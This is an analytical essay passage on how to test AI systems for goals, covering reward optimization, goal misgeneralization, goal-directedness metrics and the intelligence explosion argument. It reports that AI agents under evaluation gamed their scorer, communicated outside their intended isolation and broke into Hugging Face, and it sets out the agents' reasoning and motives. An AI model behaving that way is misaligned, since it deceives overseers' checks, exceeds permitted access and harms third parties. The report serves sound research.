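In his essay, Turner suggests looking at a system's choices to find out whether it seeks the reward itself. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The agent does not have to represent reward explicitly to count.

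An experiment by Shah and colleagues comes close to this test. They used an agent that other researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, which it could learn by following an expert. They replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed its partner and was penalised repeatedly. Its input included its past rewards, so it had evidence throughout that it was losing points. An agent that sought reward should have stopped following. This one had apparently learned to follow its partner, as we would expect on Turner's reading, although a single agent in one environment can't settle the matter for other systems.

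It is harder to tell a habit from an inner objective. In one CoinRun test, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. That rules out "get to the wall" as its goal, but a habit of moving right and a search for the rightmost position would both have taken it through the wall.

In the same test, the trained system's value function gave its highest ratings to positions just in front of the wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to its ratings across 950 images. The policy, which chose the moves, went straight past those positions. One round of training with a correct reward had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin. Langosco and colleagues do not claim that either the value function or the policy was searching for anything, and they state that their work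 does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

New obstacles would provide better evidence. If the usual route is blocked and nothing like the detour came up in training, a system that searches should still find a way to its objective, while a system of habits should get stuck or do something irrelevant. A large enough set of habits might still cover the new case, though. The most direct test would be to find the inner objective in the network, change it, and see whether the system applies all its skills to the new objective. Changing a habit should alter the system's behavior only in situations that trigger that habit.

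The Sokoban experiments provide partial evidence of a learned optimizer. Researchers redirected an agent by changing the plans in its memory, but they did not change any objective the network might use to compare plans. A network that tends to pick a shorter path because that path's two ends meet first may not be scoring its plans against an objective. It is therefore uncertain whether even this network is an optimizer under the strict definition from Hubinger and colleagues.

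### The attack on Hugging Face

All these agents operated in games, where a wrong goal lost them some points. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account of why they did this is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to examine about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

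The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each one had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, from a target program using one particular weakness. The instructions made clear that no other approach would count. But its developers estimate that about 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the intended weakness, which left many agents with no legitimate solution.

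OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from each other. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 then took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

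Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without using the intended weakness. They did not simply hand them in, because they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. From then on, much of their effort went into finding some way past this check. The reasoning that led them to Hugging Face went roughly like this:

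1. To pass, an agent had to satisfy the scorer.
2. To satisfy the scorer without a legitimate solution, it had to deceive or tamper with it.
3. To do that, it had to know how the scorer worked.
4. Hugging Face might hold information about the scorer.

OpenAI had asked only for the flag, obtained in the prescribed way. Nobody had told the agents to study the scorer or to look for it on another company's systems. The agents formed these intermediate goals themselves. The goals also rested on a mistake because, as far as METR could establish, OpenAI was not checking how the agents got their flags, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

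The investigators looked more closely at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most gave several reasons in their written reasoning.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code, or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
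| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, and solutions or other agents' records were the main motive for about 30%. These figures are rough because an AI model did the classification and the investigators had no time to check it carefully. The analysis also relies on what the agents wrote, and models can describe their own workings wrongly, as Claude did when it explained how it added 36 and 59. But the agents wrote these reasons while deciding what to do next, and the reasons fit what they then did, so the ranking is probably right even if the exact numbers are not.

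Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, so confusion about the rules does not explain it. One noted this and continued anyway, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it". At least one other decided the activity was malicious and stayed out, but such ethical concerns rarely changed what an agent did.

The agents put enormous effort into getting a pass without doing the task, which seems to count against Turner, but they do not quite meet his definition of a reward optimizer. Agents with an impossible task could not choose between completing it and getting credit for it. Some also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would help other agents. A system that cared only about its own reward would not do that, though several of these agents had already concluded that they could not pass. Turner's claim is also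 about particular training methods, and these models had learned a great deal from text, including plenty of writing about tests and how people cheat on them.

It is also unclear whether this was reward hacking or goal misgeneralization. If earlier training had rewarded these models for passing by cheating, they had learned their July behaviour from the reward, which would make it reward hacking. It could be goal misgeneralization if training had rewarded only honest passes, since the models might still have learned the goal "satisfy the scorer", which fitted those cases as well as "do the task properly", much as going right fitted the CoinRun levels.

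There are hints in both directions. OpenAI has said its agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, and one of its researchers told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. But the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to training runs that reinforced it. For the July agents, that would mean checking which passes their training rewarded and how the models obtained them.

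## How specified and learned goals differ, and how to test for them

Records of the July agents' training might explain where their goals came from, but outsiders rarely see such records. Researchers can still test a finished system for goals by changing its situation and watching what it does. Dickinson's test for rats works this way, and it gives surprising results when applied to planners and simple learners.

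### Making the outcome worthless

Dickinson and his fellow psychologist Bernard Balleine distinguished goal-directed actions from habits by devaluing the outcome. Once a rat has learned to press a lever for food, the experimenter can let it eat until it no longer wants that food, then count how often it still presses. The lever delivers nothing during the count, because a rat that kept receiving unwanted food could gradually learn to stop pressing even if pressing was a habit. If the rat presses less from the start, it must be combining what it knows about the lever with how much it now wants the food.

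The planning delivery robot passes this test, because it plans no trip to the coffee shop once the operator has deleted the goal. (A robot that has already made its plan, and carries it out without checking the goal again, will still finish that delivery, so the result depends on how often the program replans.)

The doorway learner fails. Suppose an experimenter puts it in the cell just before the reward and lets it take the last step ten times without reward. With a step size of 0.5, the value of that cell falls from 1 to about 0.001, but the doorway keeps its value of 0.81 because none of these trips passed through it.

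The experimenter then switches learning off and starts the agent in the first room. If it has learned only the straight route, it walks to the doorway and takes one step beyond. The next cell now has almost no value, so the agent turns back to the doorway. From there, the cell it has just left has the highest value of any neighbour, so the agent keeps moving back and forth between the two.

In Dickinson's terms, the planner is goal-directed and the learner has a habit. Many people would expect the reverse, because they think conventional software is mechanical and learning systems might have goals.

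But learned behaviour does not have to be habitual. Another agent could use its early trips to learn which cell each move leads to and where the reward is, then search this map before every move. When it finds the reward gone, its next search gives the doorway no value, and it stops going there. Both agents learned everything they know, and they would have walked the same route before the test. The rule-following delivery robot fails the test even though programmers wrote all its rules. The result depends on whether a system works out its actions from the current value of the outcome, which both written and learned systems can do.

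### Estimating goals from behaviour

Experimenters can't devalue an outcome if they don't know which outcome a system is pursuing. Several formal measures instead estimate how well a goal predicts the system's behaviour, much as an observer does when taking Dennett's intentional stance.

In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of two explanations of a system's behaviour. Either the system is an agent, which usually picks the best action for some goal and sometimes acts at random, or it is a device, which just turns inputs into outputs.

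In a simplified example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end, and goes towards the cheese in nine trials out of ten. An agent that wants cheese and makes a mistake 10% of the time would produce any given sequence of nine successes and one failure with probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. A device that picks a direction at random would produce it with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The observed sequence is therefore about 40 times more likely if the mouse is such an agent than if it is such a device. If the two explanations were equally likely before the trials, the agent explanation now has a probability of about 98%.

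But a device that turns towards the stronger smell nine times out of ten would predict the mouse's behaviour just as well as the agent does, so the result depends on which devices the researcher includes and how likely each one was to begin with.

In 2023, Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a criterion that could separate these two explanations. They count a system as an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change how it acts. Suppose the corridor floor now carries the mouse in the opposite direction to its steps. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the floor will step away from the cheese, while a smell-following device will still step towards it.

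The planning robot meets this criterion if an engineer updates its action table to describe the new effects. If the world changes but the table does not, the robot makes the same plan as before. A trained network with fixed weights might also carry on as before, but further training would probably adapt it. Whether the network meets the criterion therefore depends on whether the training process counts as part of the system.

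MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, criticise this approach because researchers must first label some features of the situation as mechanisms. Kenton's algorithm can find an agent in a description with these labels and none in an equivalent description without them. It also gives only a yes-or-no result.

Their own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), gives a number. For one decision with n possible actions, it is

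MEG = max over π′ of E[log π′(action) − log(1/n)]

E is the average over what the system actually does, and π′ is a policy that an ideal goal-seeker might follow. Each level of success at the goal has one such policy, the most random one that reaches that level. Using the most random policy minimizes assumptions other than the goal. MEG therefore measures how much better than random guessing we can predict the system's behavior by assuming it has this goal. For several decisions, MEG is the sum of the terms.

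The ideal policies for a single decision have the form

π′(action) = exp(β × U(action)) / sum of exp(β × U) over all actions

where U is the utility expected from an action. With β = 0, the policy is random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it picks the best action.

Suppose cheese is worth +1 to the mouse and no cheese is worth −1, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β is log 2 (using natural logarithms), because e^β / (e^β + e^−β) is then 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability of what the mouse does is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing, it is log ½ = −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

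| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.19 |

As the last row shows, a mouse that usually runs away from the cheese gets the same score as one that usually approaches it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because neither pattern is likely to be an accident, and they point out that a minus sign could mark avoidance.

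They also tested MEG in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a corner while wind pushes it towards a cliff. When they widened the goal from one square to four, the score of the best policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. They then used an algorithm to find the goal that best fitted the behaviour, and the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the specified one predicted its behaviour better.

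Moves in the first room can affect the reward only by changing when the agent reaches the doorway. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in this kind of situation, behaviour is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards what lies beyond it. Researchers therefore can't use the score to tell whether the doorway is a final goal or only a means. Removing the reward is more informative, because an agent that wants the doorway only as a means should lose interest in it once it knows the reward is gone.

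MEG also describes behaviour only in the conditions where researchers measured it. The CoinRun agent would score highly for pursuing the coin on its training levels, where the coin was always at the end. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking at how behaviour changes after an intervention.

### Language models that cut corners

A mouse with a poor sense of smell would get a low MEG score even if it were very hungry. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate ability from effort. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its capabilities to achieve a given goal:

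GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its capabilities − random result)

In a simple test of how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model can measure blocks well enough to average 17 cm, but its towers average only 16.5 cm. Its score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain it was capable of, or 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A model that measures blocks poorly can still score 1 if it builds towers as tall as its ability allows.

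The models could measure a block any number of times. A single measurement of a 10 cm block was typically off by about 1 cm, so averaging several gave a better estimate. Everitt and colleagues tested how well each model could measure by having it estimate the height of a single block as a separate task. They then simulated 10,000 towers to calculate how well the model could have done with that accuracy.

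In a second task, the models were told the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. A third task also required them to build the towers, while the program replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. In the last task, the models also had to measure the blocks themselves.

None of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was clearly fully goal-directed on the tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it went ahead without them, and its towers were not the best possible.

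The score was fairly consistent across tasks and clearly different from performance. On the building task, no model was perfect, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash used nearly all their ability. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers when that was the only task, but did no better than the others when it also had to plan them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still performed below its ability.

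These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about today's systems. They are also hard to interpret, because Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt, and developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing one of those goals effectively.

Another experiment with a language model comes close to a devaluation test. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, GPT-OSS-20B had to fetch a key to open a door that blocked its way, and it succeeded in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay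 on one of them, the model picked up the key about two-thirds of the time.

The model did much better than the doorway learner, since it usually left the useless key alone when the door was gone. Its remaining attraction to the key might be something like a habit from earlier training, since the text it learned from presumably contains many keys worth having. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or mirrored the grid, so it was not simply reacting to the layout.

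### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A system that fails a task may be pursuing a wrong goal, or it may not be pursuing anything consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigate which of these becomes more common as models grow and tasks get harder. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much its behaviour differs between attempts at the same task. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error.

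Suppose a robot's task is to put Sam's cup on a mark. If it always puts the cup 3 cm to the right, it looks as if it has the wrong target. Its squared error is 9, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. If it instead misses by 3 cm to the right half the time and 3 cm to the left the other half, it looks unreliable. The squared error is still 9, but the average position is now on the mark, so all the error is variance and the incoherence is 1.

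Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This also happened when they compared long and short attempts at the same question, even though both groups were about equally accurate. The fact that harder questions take longer could therefore explain only part of the pattern.

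Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but tended to be less consistent on the hardest questions, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple optimization program step by step. Increasing the size reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

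They conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. The measurements support part of this conclusion, but there are three reasons for caution.

First, incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance. If bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, incoherence rises from 50% to 67% even though the system has become more reliable. Second, the tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives fitted those tasks well. They warn that if an objective is badly specified, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as models improve.

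The third reason is that an agent's behaviour can vary between attempts even if it pursues a goal with determination within each one. Only a small share of the agents that OpenAI launched in July joined the attack on Hugging Face, so behaviour varied a lot across runs, but the agents that did attack worked towards the scorer through many steps. A safety team has to worry about those runs even if most others go differently.

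Combining several attempts effectively reduces variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. This works for exam questions, but an agent that has deleted a file or sent a message usually can't undo that and try again.

### Do the measures describe the system?

Rajcic and Søgaard object that measures of goal-directedness show how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Some of their examples raise more serious problems for these measures than others do.

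In one, the mouse wanders through a maze that contains no cheese. No route is better than another, so MEG is 0 whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is also the highest score available in this maze, which would make every mouse equally directed at the cheese. This objection seems weak, because a score of 0 means the behaviour provides no evidence of goals, and MacDermott and colleagues say that a mouse could still have goals without such evidence.

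Their question about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. Researchers have to choose which possibilities to include in the formal model, and the score depends on their choice. At the extreme, any policy without randomness gets the maximum MEG score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For that reason, MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text.

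Goals are harder to infer when a second mouse competes for the cheese. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, an observer has to consider what each mouse expects the other to do. The diagrams behind MEG leave out this mutual influence, and game-theoretic methods that include it quickly require too much computation. This is a practical problem for agents like those in July, some of which damaged their own attempts to help others.

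Researchers might try to avoid these difficulties by looking inside the system. Xu and Rivera reasoned that a system that is rarely rewarded has to look further ahead. They trained versions of Llama-2-7B with feedback on every token in a text or on only one random token, then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of model apart by their internal numbers. The classifier also worked on models trained with a different set of mathematical problems. But it detected a difference in training, and researchers would need a further argument to show that this difference amounts to goal-directedness.

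Rajcic and Søgaard ran a similar test on up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Their classifier could not tell from the weights which task a network had learned. They conclude that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that it has no recognisable signature. The experiment is limited evidence for this broad claim, because the networks only sorted points into classes, and Butlin would deny that they had goals. In a network that plays Sokoban, researchers found plans in the network's memory and changed its route by editing those plans.

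Interventions like that are probably the best answer to the objection. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about it. For example, if someone turns a thermostat's dial from 20 to 18 degrees, the room settles at 18 and returns there after a window has been open. The dial is a part of the thermostat that determines which temperature it maintains, and turning it has the same effect whether or not anyone describes the thermostat as having a goal.

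Rajcic and Søgaard are still right that an observer has to make some choices. If someone tilts the bowl holding the marble, the marble settles at a new lowest point and returns there after a push, just as the room returns to its new temperature. The marble passes the test only if the observer counts the bowl as part of the system and its shape as stored information. An intervention can show that a part controls which outcome a system reaches, but people still have to decide where the system ends and whether that kind of control is enough for a goal.

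Experiments also leave the right description of a goal partly open. If editing a network sends an agent to a red door instead of a blue one, the edit might have changed a goal about doors or a goal about colours. Further experiments can rule out one of these, but they can't settle every finer distinction. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, but they would rather observe agents in realistic simulations than look for a goal inside the agents.

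### Programs, planners and trained systems compared

The table compares a hand-written program, such as the A320's braking logic, with a planner and a system trained by reward. Language-model agents belong mainly in the last column, but they also receive a written task.

| | Hand-written program | Planner | Trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the goal recorded? | In requirements documents, with only its consequences in the code | In a goal condition stored as data | In the weights, if anywhere; the reward function records what the designers specified |
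| Who derives the subgoals? | Analysts and programmers | The search, using a table of actions that people wrote | Training, or the trained network as it runs |
| Does changing the stated goal change behaviour? | Only after someone rewrites the code | Yes, the next time it plans | A new reward has no effect without further training; a new written task usually does |
| What happens in unforeseen conditions? | It follows its rules, even if they no longer serve their purpose | It finds another route if its action table covers the conditions | It may adapt, behave erratically or skilfully pursue a substitute goal |
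| Can people read off the goal? | From the documents, but often not from the code | Yes | Only by inference from experiments |

The planner is the easiest of the three to inspect and redirect. The operator who typed "no mail is waiting" could see the mistake in the goal condition and correct it. To correct a trained system's goal, engineers first have to find out what it is, and then usually have to change the weights, which may also affect other behaviour.

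A language-model agent is less transparent than a planner, though it can seem equally transparent because the user's instructions are in plain English. Changing those instructions does change what the agent does, often completely. But the July agents had clear instructions about which method would count, and many of them still looked for a way around the scorer.

The three kinds of system differ most under unforeseen conditions. At Warsaw, the braking logic required a condition that was not yet true. A planner whose table omits a flooded runway would make a plan that doesn't allow for one. People can trace both failures to a statement about the world that somebody wrote down or left out. They could find no such statement when the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, so researchers had to test it on a series of new levels to work out what it was heading for.

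### A threshold or a matter of degree

Some philosophers would say that none of these systems is really an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, argue that every autonomous system starts with goals from its designer or from evolution, and becomes an agent only if it can form new goals from its own experience. A capuchin monkey that learns from others to crack food open with a stone may go on to try cracking many other things. A Mars rover, however well it drives, never forms a new goal of its own.

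They concluded in 2024 that the language models of the time fell short of genuine agency, because developers prepared them for particular uses and decided what they should learn. They were more impressed by a simulated town from 2023, where each inhabitant was run by a language model, kept memories and used them to make plans. They thought one could argue that these characters were genuine agents within the simulation.

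The case for a sharp threshold for agency is largely practical. People trust agents and give them responsibilities, but they only rely on machines and keep safeguards in place. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil worry that describing agency in degrees would blur this distinction. They are responding to the philosophers Symons and Abumusab, who think it is more realistic and useful to study agency in terms of dimensions and degrees.

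It is hard to draw the line at forming new goals. The planning robot adopts the subgoal of having coffee, but this presumably doesn't count, because the subgoal doesn't come from the robot's own history. The program that found the doorway by looking for bottlenecks is harder to dismiss, because it acquired a lasting goal from its own experience. Yet hardly anyone would trust it with responsibilities. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil could reply that programmers wrote the rule for choosing bottlenecks, but evolution shaped how monkeys learn, and they don't count that against monkeys.

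The threshold is also a poor guide to which safeguards a system needs. While they worked, the July agents formed the goal of studying the scorer, partly in response to messages from other agents. They would have needed tighter containment whether or not philosophers counted that goal as the agents' own.

Treating agency as a matter of degree fits the evidence better, as long as systems aren't all ranked on a single scale. The planning robot immediately drops a worthless goal but never learns from its mistakes. The doorway learner picks up its route from experience but keeps following it after the reward is gone. Neither is simply more of an agent than the other. Because of these differences, deleting the goal is enough to stop the planner, but the learner has to be retrained or switched off.

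## The argument for an intelligence explosion and its premise about intelligence

The planning robot and the doorway learner do not fit on a single scale of agency. The argument for an intelligence explosion also depends on a scale, which ranks systems from less to more intelligent. I. J. Good made the argument in a few sentences in 1965. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) divided it into premises so that opponents would have to say which one they reject.

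### Good's argument

With the steps filled in, Good's reasoning about his ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, is:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine is better at it than any human.
2. It can therefore design a better machine than humans can.
3. Humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
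4. That machine can design a better one again, and so on.

Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation of the passage ends before this condition, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. The condition is about whether people could safely leave inventing to the machine, not whether the explosion would happen. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

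The definition alone doesn't establish step 4. By definition, the first machine is better than humans at designing machines. Its successor is better in some respect, but that respect might be proving theorems, and a better theorem prover need not be a better designer. The argument also leaves open whether a machine that could design a better one would do so. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine", which suggests that people would set it the task, as in his 1962 essay.

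### From human level to superintelligence

Chalmers uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
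3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise carries the qualification "absent defeaters", and so does the conclusion that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster.

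The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

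Chalmers supports the third premise with a mathematical induction. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is one that AIₙ created and that exceeds AIₙ by at least δ. The argument then goes:

- If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
- Whenever there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
- If the series continues, it eventually reaches AI++.

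Many small steps need not add up to superintelligence, so Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100. If each system is 10% more intelligent than its creator, the 49th system has more than 100 times the starting level of intelligence.

Chalmers supports the second line of the induction with the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument. A parody that he recounts in his 2012 follow-up, *The Singularity: A Reply*, shows why the argument needs it. A teacher imagined a "superteacher", better at teaching than any existing one. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, the parody goes, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers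 doubts this, partly because a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. A defender of Good's argument has to explain why designing machines is different from training teachers.

In a 2012 symposium on Chalmers's paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking improvements reaches a limit. For example, if intelligence rises by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, it levels off about 21% above where it started. Chalmers answers in his follow-up that his definitions rule out such a series, because they require every system to exceed its creator by at least δ. This keeps the argument valid, but Chalmers acknowledges that someone who expects shrinking gains can deny that there will always be another system that far ahead.

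McDermott also argued that nobody can extend a method without limit. Chalmers replies that he needs extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, where a small extension is enough, and that more intelligent systems would later find new methods. This corrects a misreading, but his expectation that greater intelligence will keep producing better methods is close to the proportionality thesis.

### What "absent defeaters" leaves out

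A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Possible defeaters include a war, an energy shortage, a ban on the research, or a machine's lack of interest in building a successor.

The term "defeater" covers only some of the things that could prevent an explosion. If it covered all of them, the conclusion would be trivial. If more intelligent machines turned out to be no better at design, the third premise would be false, and Chalmers could not save it by calling this a defeater. But the clause does make it true by definition that, without defeaters, a system that can create a more intelligent successor will create one. The argument therefore provides no evidence that any system would actually do so.

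Chalmers reports that the philosopher Jesse Prinz, in his contribution to the symposium, starts from an argument that superintelligent beings would run so many simulated worlds that we probably live in one. Prinz then suggests that our creators would destroy us before we built an AI++ that could threaten them. Chalmers replies that most simulations would probably run unobserved and could be sealed off, so their creators would have little to fear. Prinz also mentions disease, environmental destruction and weapons. Chalmers can answer all of this by saying that a catastrophe is a defeater, and that he claims only what would happen without one. That defence is fair, but it means that someone could accept all three premises and still think an explosion very unlikely.

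The argument relies on three assumptions that Good's passage does not defend, and Chalmers treats each of them differently.

| Assumption | Where the argument needs it | Good in 1965 | Chalmers in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is a quantity that people can compare across systems | In the definitions of AI+, AI++ and δ | Implied by "better machines" | States it as a simplification, then offers a version without it |
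| The proportionality thesis | In the step from each system to its successor | Unstated | States it and defends it briefly |
| Systems use their capacity to create successors | In the step from "can" to "will" | Unstated | Sets it aside with "absent defeaters" |

Chalmers states these assumptions openly. He considers a failure to use the capacity the most serious of the obstacles, and lack of motivation the most likely cause of that failure.

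### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Good's definition avoids part of the difficulty of comparing intelligence, because a machine that beats humans at every intellectual activity counts as more intelligent whichever activities matter most. The comparison is harder when each system is better than the other at some activities. On his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly gives the example of a squirrel, which can remember the exact location of several thousand acorns for years. Humans can't do that, though they surpass squirrels at most other things.

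Suppose one machine scores 9 for programming and 3 for judging people, and another scores 5 and 6. If both abilities count equally, the first machine ranks higher, with an average of 6 against 5.5. If judging people counts twice as much, the second ranks higher, with about 5.7 against 5. The machines are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on how much someone chose to value each ability.

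Defenders of a single scale can point to human test results. A dispute on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog over whether "superintelligence" is a coherent concept turned to g, the "general factor" of human intelligence. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and g accounts for a large share of the differences in their scores. Chalmers accepts that many researchers believe in g, but he warns that abilities that go together in humans may not go together in machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects ranking all minds on one line. According to the paper, neither an excellent IQ test result nor a blunder on an easy task shows whether an AI system has broad abilities.

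Chalmers would need more than a ranking of systems by intelligence. A ranking would be enough to identify AI+, but to identify AI++ we have to compare the gap between a human and a mouse with the gap between a machine and a human. To say that a machine has 100 times human intelligence, we need a scale on which ratios mean something. IQ scores do not provide one, since a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70.

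Chalmers himself points out that the argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another. If humans score 100 and each generation of machines doubles the score, the seventh generation reaches 12,800, which is 128 times the human level. Replacing every score with its base-10 logarithm keeps the machines in the same order, but humans then score 2 and the seventh generation about 4.1, so on this scale these machines are only about twice as intelligent as humans.

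The seventh generation can do the same things on either scale, so changing the scale does not refute the argument. But it does mean that "100 times human intelligence" is alarming only if we know what machines at that level can do. Chalmers accepts this and restricts the argument to measures that match ordinary judgements of intelligence closely enough that a high score is impressive.

Chalmers uses the same restriction against Selmer Bringsjord, who measured intelligence by the class of problems a system can compute in principle. An ordinary computer program can never create a program in a higher class, so on that measure there is no explosion. Chalmers replies that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to one class, which leaves plenty of room for machines more intelligent than Einstein.

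Dennett (2012) raises a different worry about measurement in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, a commentary mostly about consciousness. According to Chalmers, Dennett objects that any measure people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers responds that a human-centred measure still captures something we care about, so an explosion in it would be enormously important. That is true, but a quantity can matter to us without helping a machine design better machines. Awret (2012) reports in the symposium's *Introduction* that even Marcus Hutter, who thought an explosion likely, wanted a better definition of intelligence.

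### An explosion without "intelligence"

Chalmers's main reply is to replace general intelligence with two more specific capacities, G and H. G has to be self-amplifying, and H is something we care about, such as the ability to do science. In the original argument, intelligence has both roles.

To make this precise, let G(x) be the amount of G that system x has, and let G′(x) be the most G that x could give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if two conditions hold:

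- We can create a system with more G than we have: G′(us) > G(us).
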